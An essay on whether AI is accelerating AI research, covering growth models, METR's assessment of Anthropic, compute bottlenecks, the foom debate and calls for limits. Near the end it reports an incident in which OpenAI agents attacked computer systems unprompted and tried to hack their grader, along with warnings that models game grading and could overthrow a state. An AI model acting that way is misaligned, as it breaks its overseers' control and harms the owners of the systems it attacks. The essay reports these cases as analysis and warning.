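Faster AI research feeds on itself only if the extra progress speeds up research again, by enough to make up for discoveries getting harder to find. Even a large speed-up may not do this. A lab whose research runs twice as fast makes what used to be two years of progress every year, and if nothing else changes, it will still be working at that pace a decade later.

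### How long each doubling takes

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when faster AI research feeds on itself. They measure a lab's software by its algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a new method trains an equally capable model with half the computing power. By one simple measure, matching OpenAI's early model GPT-2 took 1/700 as much training in 2026 as in 2019, so A doubled about every nine months.

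In the standard growth model,

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

R is research effort, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. With β = 1 and steady effort, each doubling of A halves its growth rate.

When people supply the research effort, a lab has to keep hiring to maintain steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that the same has been true in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. But if AI supplies the effort, better software also increases the effort. If effort (R) grows in proportion to the level of software (A), the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ/β is greater than 1.

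If β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, then at λ = 1.2 each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. At λ = 0.7, each takes 23% more, so they take 14.8 and 18.2 months. Progress then slows down even though AI is doing all the research, so full automation doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. At λ = 1.2, the doublings would become so short that infinitely many would fit into eight years. No real software can improve without limit, so the ratio would have to fall at some point, though software could improve a lot before then.

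Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that effort grows in exact proportion to A. They ask whether AI progress could undergo *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that it speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. For acceleration to be self-sustaining, a one-point rise in the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9%.

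Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by 2.4, while the required 15% would multiply it by 4. The loop was about 60% as strong as it needed to be, which corresponds to a λ/β of roughly 0.6 in the simpler model. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has been rising, so the condition could be met soon. They call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helped them.

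### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR had much better data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". The data included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

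Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, although the labs give it free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true multiple could plausibly be closer to 1.3 or 3. Agents already do best on well-specified tasks, so the pace on messier work could be quite different.

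The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case other developers' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

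The result also depends on which of Anthropic's models are counted. Mowshowitz, who finds the acceleration unsurprising, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview and no other change of pace, but this is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fitted the data quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a steeper trend adds to progress every month, whereas a jump might not happen again.

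METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it. The redactions covered most of METR's strongest evidence and included its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The missing evidence might not have settled the question. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

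METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Training compute is only part of a lab's computing power. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more of them as AI made its researchers more productive. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

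software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and the lab also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, whereas the extra labour alone would raise it by only 46%. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50% once this growth in compute is taken into account.

It would be a mistake to use a figure that credits AI for the extra chips to predict what AI could do without more of them. Crediting AI this way may be fair when explaining Anthropic's past, since one could argue that the chips became worth buying because AI could use them.

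After METR's assessment, a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running forum thread, offered another explanation. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. The best ECI scores across the industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

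Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that several causes may have started the acceleration, but that AI is probably most of the reason it has continued. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence. Continued fast progress is not enough to show that AI sustained it, since OpenAI's models also kept up their faster pace after 2024 without much help from agents. METR may have had better reasons that Anthropic redacted. There is therefore good public evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much weaker evidence that AI was the main cause.

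### Anthropic's "factor of 2"

Whether the figure is above or below two matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, AI has dramatically accelerated progress if overall capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if it is plausible that AI caused the increase.

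In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below "a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the private report's figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

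The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, but the two descriptions give different impressions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

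By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, though this isn't certain even if METR's estimate is right. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's baseline is too high if AI was already helping in 2025, so the acceleration would be larger than METR estimated. It would be smaller if progress was faster in some earlier period.

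In October, METR reviewed another part of the same risk report with much less access than it had for the November work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The public has to take on trust much of what METR saw for the November work.

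### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The month before, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had instead found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

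AI was writing most of Google's production code by then, so the finding is an example of AI doing a large share of the work without a matching increase in speed. It doesn't contradict METR's finding, since the two labs may differ in how well their models do research and how they use those models.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression. In an interview covered by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, using the term in its loosest sense, to mean AI helping to build its successors. AI could account for a large part of a lab's gains without raising its overall pace, for example if other sources of progress had slowed. Google's position may also have changed since October. The interview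 isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Google has not published a new measurement alongside it.

On 22 November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its models' pretraining loss, which here measures their errors in predicting OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, also from November, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

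This change is harder to explain by the spread of reasoning models, because pretraining comes before reinforcement learning. But the record doesn't show why the loss fell faster. AI or people may have found better training methods, or OpenAI may have spent much more on training. The recent period is also under a year long, so one very successful model could account for much of the change. A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls also doesn't mean that research is seven times as fast. OpenAI itself described an "avalanche" of AI-driven advances in pretraining as a future possibility, perhaps as soon as 2027.

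### What staff say about their own speed

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is simple but unreliable, because people are bad at judging this. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at estimating.

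The answer also depends on whether one asks about speed or value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median answer was that AI had made participants 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason is that AI helps most with low-value tasks, including some that nobody would otherwise have done. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to suspect these figures were too high.

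The median respondent in Anthropic's March survey reported about a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this literally to mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff get four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

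Cotra argues that METR's result implies an even larger gain. A lab's models get better through bigger training runs and better software. If each supplied half of past progress, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply labour by four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from their internal models.

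The match between ten and twelve is weaker support than it seems, because METR's trial gives us reason to doubt estimates like twelve. If AI only doubles researchers' labour, then by the same reasoning software progress would be 1.4 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 times as fast. Most of the doubling that METR measured would then need another explanation, such as more chips for experiments or a late benefit from reinforcement learning. So AI can have caused most of the acceleration only if researchers have become several times as productive or labour matters more than this model assumes.

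Counting output avoids some of the problems with asking people. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's total output. In a simple model where coding contributes a third of research output, an eightfold increase in coding multiplies the total by the cube root of eight, which is 2. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which Anthropic doubts. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. METR also tried to avoid self-reports by analysing 5,305 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, to see whether the transcripts could set an upper limit on the gain.

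### Whether computing power runs short

Even a very large gain in research labour might not keep progress accelerating if experiments still need chips. Suppose testing an idea takes a researcher a week of work and then a week on a cluster that is already full. Speeding up the researcher can at most double the rate at which the lab tests ideas, unless the lab buys more chips or learns more from each experiment.

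Greenblatt's formula is less restrictive, because extra labour always speeds up progress. With research compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. But using this formula in the growth model can still turn acceleration into slowdown. If A raises only the labour part of research effort, the condition for acceleration becomes 0.55 · λ/β > 1. At λ = 1.2 and β = 1, the left side is 0.66, so each doubling takes 27% more time than the last instead of 13% less.

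Better judgement can partly make up for a shortage of chips. In TasteVal, the best model needed less than half as much chip time as the experts to reach the same score. If such gains continued, a lab could make more progress with the same cluster. But some improvements may appear only in very large training runs, and small experiments would miss them, however well chosen.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three steps. A more capable model supplies more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces a more capable model. Davidson thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence that the first step works better than expected. A moderate rise in ECI seems to have brought a large increase in labour.

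A shortage of chips would show up in the second step. Davidson argues that Anthropic has already doubled its pace through more labour without hitting a limit, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A limit could still appear a bit later, which Davidson has always considered more plausible. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but this doesn't rule out an obstacle after that, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

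Davidson's argument about the second step works only if Anthropic sped up mainly by adding labour. If Tadepalli is right that its research compute grew along with its labour, Anthropic has not yet tested how much adding labour speeds up research without more chips. There could then still be a serious compute bottleneck that the company has so far avoided by spending money on chips.

Davidson draws a different lesson for people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If progress has sped up without much more research effort, each unit of effort must now bring more improvement than it used to, which means the third step is stronger. The arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning is one example of such a change. A stronger third step would also help the loop sustain itself if it lasted, but a single technique may not keep producing large gains for long.

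The supply of chips can also grow. Cunningham and colleagues model a wider loop in which better AI raises economic output, and some of the proceeds pay for more computing power and data. This could relieve a bottleneck, but only as fast as suppliers can build factories, power plants and data centres, and limited electricity and capital could also slow it. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI. With those figures, researchers could tell how much of Anthropic's doubled pace would remain if it stopped buying chips.

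## What reports of self-improvement say about AGI and superintelligence

In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg moves from "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves to the claim that superintelligence is "now in sight", with only one sentence in between. The first supports the second only if the improvement meets three conditions. It has to be general, so that a system that gets better at one job also gets better at most others. It has to make AI better at improving AI, for many rounds before the gains run out. It also has to extend to work that no program can check, such as choosing which problem to study. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would have to do that work too. Zuckerberg's own example, an agent that edits Facebook's ranking code, is too narrow to meet the first condition.

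### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over a similar inference when AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017. Since 2008 they had been debating whether a single AI might outgrow the rest of the world within weeks or hours, which they called "foom". Hanson doubted it because he expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies, which no single project could quickly replace.

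*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by Yudkowsky's research institute MIRI, counts the program as evidence for his side. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, had a simpler design than its predecessors, and came from one lab. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against that speed. He also pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had not needed to redesign itself, so "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

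Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, and Hanson's reply focused on this. Hanson argued that their dispute was about one system overtaking the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of the simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, which computer science already had. Most real problems, he said, take complicated combinations of such tools. He thought the best evidence would be how complex strong, broad systems turned out to be, once they existed.

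Large language models are such systems, and they partly support each side. The transformer, a fairly simple design, works for text, images and speech, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But these models get much of their ability from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written about 15 years after the debate began, gives Hanson a slight edge. Yudkowsky rightly dismissed Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson considered promising. But Yudkowsky expected improvements to one AI to be hard to apply to another, and in practice a better transformer helps almost everyone who uses transformers. He also thought algorithms mattered far more than computing power, and guessed that a 1996 desktop computer might be enough to run a human-level mind.

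His point about speed has held up better, at least in areas where a program can check the answers. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem in about three years. That is very fast, but much slower than foom, and it took the work of a whole industry.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, give their account of why success at games didn't lead to general AI. Game-playing agents learned in simulators with precisely defined rewards, and "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems in the real world. Researchers turned to human text instead, and AI gained much broader abilities but lost AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

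"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that the next generation of AI will combine imitation of human data with learning from experience, as in self-play. Imitation can make a model competent at what people already do, but a proof that nobody has found is not in the training data. Human data that could still improve a strong model is also running out. A fixed method of generating more won't help for long, because the data has to get harder as the model improves, as it did in self-play. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

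Outside mathematics, Silver and Sutton propose rewarding agents for measured results. When an expert grades a plan before anyone tries it, the agent gets no credit for a good idea that the expert fails to recognise. A health assistant could instead learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. A neural network would choose and combine such measurements to suit each user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would help correct its choices.

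The main objection concerns those rewards. A tutor rewarded for exam results may drill past papers, so a better score is poor evidence that the student can hold a conversation. Asking users whether they are satisfied helps only if they can judge the result. Steven Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents that are more like MuZero than language models. He strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about people. His objection is more worrying because he doesn't dispute the forecast of superhuman ability.

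Real-world experience is also slow to collect. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in a few days, but a health assistant that has to wait a month to see whether its advice worked gets only twelve results a year from each user. It can have millions of users, but more computing power would not shorten the wait. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could plan with a learned model of the world, as MuZero did with games. Planning this way would reduce the delay but not remove it, because the model's predictions would still need correcting against real results.

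### Three kinds of recursive improvement

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), discusses what might happen after AGI. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and describes four routes to it that could run in parallel: developers keep scaling up AGI, developers find a fundamentally new method, many AGI agents work together, or AI improves AI recursively.

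They then divide recursive improvement into three kinds, by analogy with human evolution. In the *genetic* kind, AI improves the code and designs of later AI systems, including their chips. In the *memetic* kind, AI produces things that later systems can learn from or reuse, such as proofs, software tools and training data. In the *cooperative* kind, agents specialise, and the group puts the resources it saves into growing and specialising further.

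AlphaZero is their example of the memetic kind. Its games trained the next version of its network, while its "genetic" setup stayed fixed. In a lab whose agents rewrite its training software, that setup changes too.

Human genes change slowly, so people owe most of their recent gains to culture and the division of labour. Developers can change an AI's code in minutes, so improvement through the equivalent of genetic change may matter much more for AI than for people. Genewein and colleagues are less sure about improvement through cooperation, because today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel and little from real specialisation.

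They list seven possible obstacles on the way to ASI:

- Developers may run out of good training data.
- Money, chips and energy may not grow fast enough.
- Neural networks trained roughly as they are now may not be enough.
- Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out.
- Models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones.
- There may be no reliable way to score general ability beyond the human level.
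- Governments or companies may deliberately slow things down.

Genewein and colleagues suggest a possible remedy for each obstacle but leave open how much each obstacle matters. As research gets harder, a lab could use more artificial researchers. They cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. Effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). At that rate, a lab could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months.

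That calculation depends heavily on the extra spending. Without it, effective computing power grows about 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase takes almost two years. That is still much faster than training people, but the calculation covers only the computing power the artificial researchers need for thinking. They would also need chips for their experiments, so they would face the same shortage that could stop faster research at today's labs from speeding up further research.

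Genewein and colleagues don't predict whether recursive improvement will produce growth that keeps speeding up or will soon stall because nobody can evaluate the results fast enough. They also point out that ASI may not need recursion, since millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, might already qualify. Zuckerberg could therefore be right about superintelligence even if the glimpses he described play no part in producing it.

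### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks work that can't be checked is a smaller problem than it looks, because AI research can mostly be checked. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he treats mathematics as a preview of AI development. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Mathematicians value good questions highly because they want understanding, but labs mostly want training methods that work, so they would gain a great deal from AI that works through thousands of modest ideas.

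Drawing on conversations with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, Patel argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas. If many advances are like this, AI could find them through persistence and wide reading, without unusual research taste.

Patel's comparison is weakest on the time and compute that checking takes. A proof checker can test a finished proof with little compute, and a proof that passes is valid everywhere. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it at that scale can take thousands of chips for weeks. So even if AI research can be checked in principle, it may allow far fewer attempts than mathematics does.

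Others objected that Patel had left out the hardest part. Cindy Wu wrote that before AI can improve a metric, somebody has to define one it can't game, and that this is most of the work of building AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good metrics exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters a new video game. He adds that a real advance usually improves many measures at once. For example, researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

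He also cites a study he helped fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. The data improved mainly because machine learning researchers filtered it better and generated more of it, which AI could plausibly learn to do. But the study covered public pretraining datasets. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often built around artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Those tasks need evaluators of their own, so Wu's objection applies more strongly to them.

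Patel suggests another test, which is how fast an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. Genewein and colleagues use nearly the same example to argue for caution. They think a model limited to pre-Newtonian science would be very unlikely to work out the theory, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. People developed those concepts by interacting with the world, and an AI that had to do the same could progress no faster than its experiments allowed. Running the test could in principle settle this disagreement, but there may be too little text from before 1700 to train a capable model.

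Patel also answers the objection that these gains are narrow. He says GPT-6 can't edit his videos, but it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models, and thinks that would be enough to make AI general.

GPT-3 came out in 2020, so this means about six years of progress in one year. METR estimated a doubling of pace for Anthropic. If research tasks are done one after another, a sixfold speed-up requires AI to do at least 83% of the work, even if it does its part instantly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, or about 4,000-fold over six years. No lab could buy that much extra computing power in a year, so better methods would have to make up for most of it.

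### Forecasts and warnings in late 2026

Patel concludes that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said this was most of a decade away. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), many others moved their forecasts at about the same time, largely in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

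According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers go ahead as fast as they can, and wants them to pause work on better algorithms until safety and security catch up. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (November 2026) reports his reasoning that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. So a weak evaluator, which held back R-Zero, may not hold back a more capable system and may instead teach it the wrong thing.

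In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both think that even a chance of about 20% is high enough to require a serious plan.

These people are forecasting different things. Patel means AI as good as the best expert in each field, Christiano means AI strong enough to defeat a state, and Genewein and colleagues mean AI more capable than a large organisation. A forecaster could reasonably give each a different date.

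In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models will be superhuman at engineering large clusters of chips within a few years. He argues that this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature", and he doubts that it will lead to general superintelligence. He suspects that researchers at the labs expect AI to replace them because they see how quickly it is getting better at engineering.

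Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said in an Associated Press story published by ABC News that prominent researchers have tried for years to get models to train and improve new ones, with minor gains and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute answered in the same story that labs are now much closer to such leaps, and pointed to Anthropic's charts of how much research AI is doing. Those charts measure AI's share of the work, so they would look much the same if Claude were making many small improvements, which is roughly what Thickstun describes.

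Agents failed on open-ended NeurIPS questions, which supports Salvaggio's doubt that gains on checkable tasks will spread to other abilities. Patel's best reply is that a lab may not need much open-ended research.

### From AGI to RSI

The AlphaGo comparison can make the inference from self-improvement to superintelligence look more direct than it is. In Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Deni Ellis Béchard introduces Good's intelligence explosion and tells readers who find it far-fetched to consider AlphaGo Zero. He then describes Good's machine as one that rewrites itself. AlphaGo Zero never did that, but it does show that a program with a reliable evaluator can surpass the best people without copying them. Béchard is more careful later, noting that people still set the goals for today's systems and decide what counts as progress.

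He also quotes Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who wrote in October 2025 that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'" and described the current stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Less than a year later, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen at Anthropic. Claude had become much more capable in between, but part of the change was in terminology, since Clark's description would still fit the company in August 2026, when none of its research was fully autonomous.

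*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the sudden popularity of "RSI" to Anthropic's June 2026 essay about code written by Claude. OpenAI soon wrote that it also saw "early signs" of RSI, and Japan's Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. The article quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who said the latest very large seed funding rounds went to startups focused on the trend. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

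RSI has a commercial advantage over AGI as a company's goal. A company that announces AGI has to defend the claim that its AI can do most of what people can. But "RSI" also has a much weaker sense, and METR (2026) noted in July that Elon Musk and Patel both use it. A company can truthfully report RSI in that sense, and investors may think an intelligence explosion is beginning.

Some of those involved have a lot of money at stake. David Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a startup valued at $5 billion that wants to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Silver argued for learning from experience before this, and he may have started the company because he believes in it, but he now also has a financial interest in the argument. Anthropic went public in November, and Salvaggio reports that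 it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled came out two weeks earlier.

### Companies that ask for a slowdown

The companies that report self-improvement have also asked for limits on it, which would be odd if their reports were only a sales pitch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for limits. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack into the grader that scored them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

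He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he also proposed legal "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He doesn't go nearly as far as Christiano, since he still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to get there first. OpenAI was also cautious, writing that rapid RSI is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

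Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies regulate themselves and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. A company in the lead loses less from a slowdown than its rivals do. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so a reputation for caution helps it hire.

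Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, which exposes it to criticism whether or not its rivals follow. The proposed industry-wide limits would bind Anthropic only if its competitors accepted them too, so it risks little by asking for them. Even so, a firm that only wanted to impress investors could do that without inviting legislation against what it was advertising. The simplest explanation is that Amodei largely believes what he says about recursive self-improvement, and that saying it also suits the company.

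A sincere belief is limited evidence, though, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed. Amodei can see data that outsiders can't, and that is a good reason to take his warning seriously, but we can't tell from his belief whether Claude's gains will continue or extend to work that nobody knows how to score.
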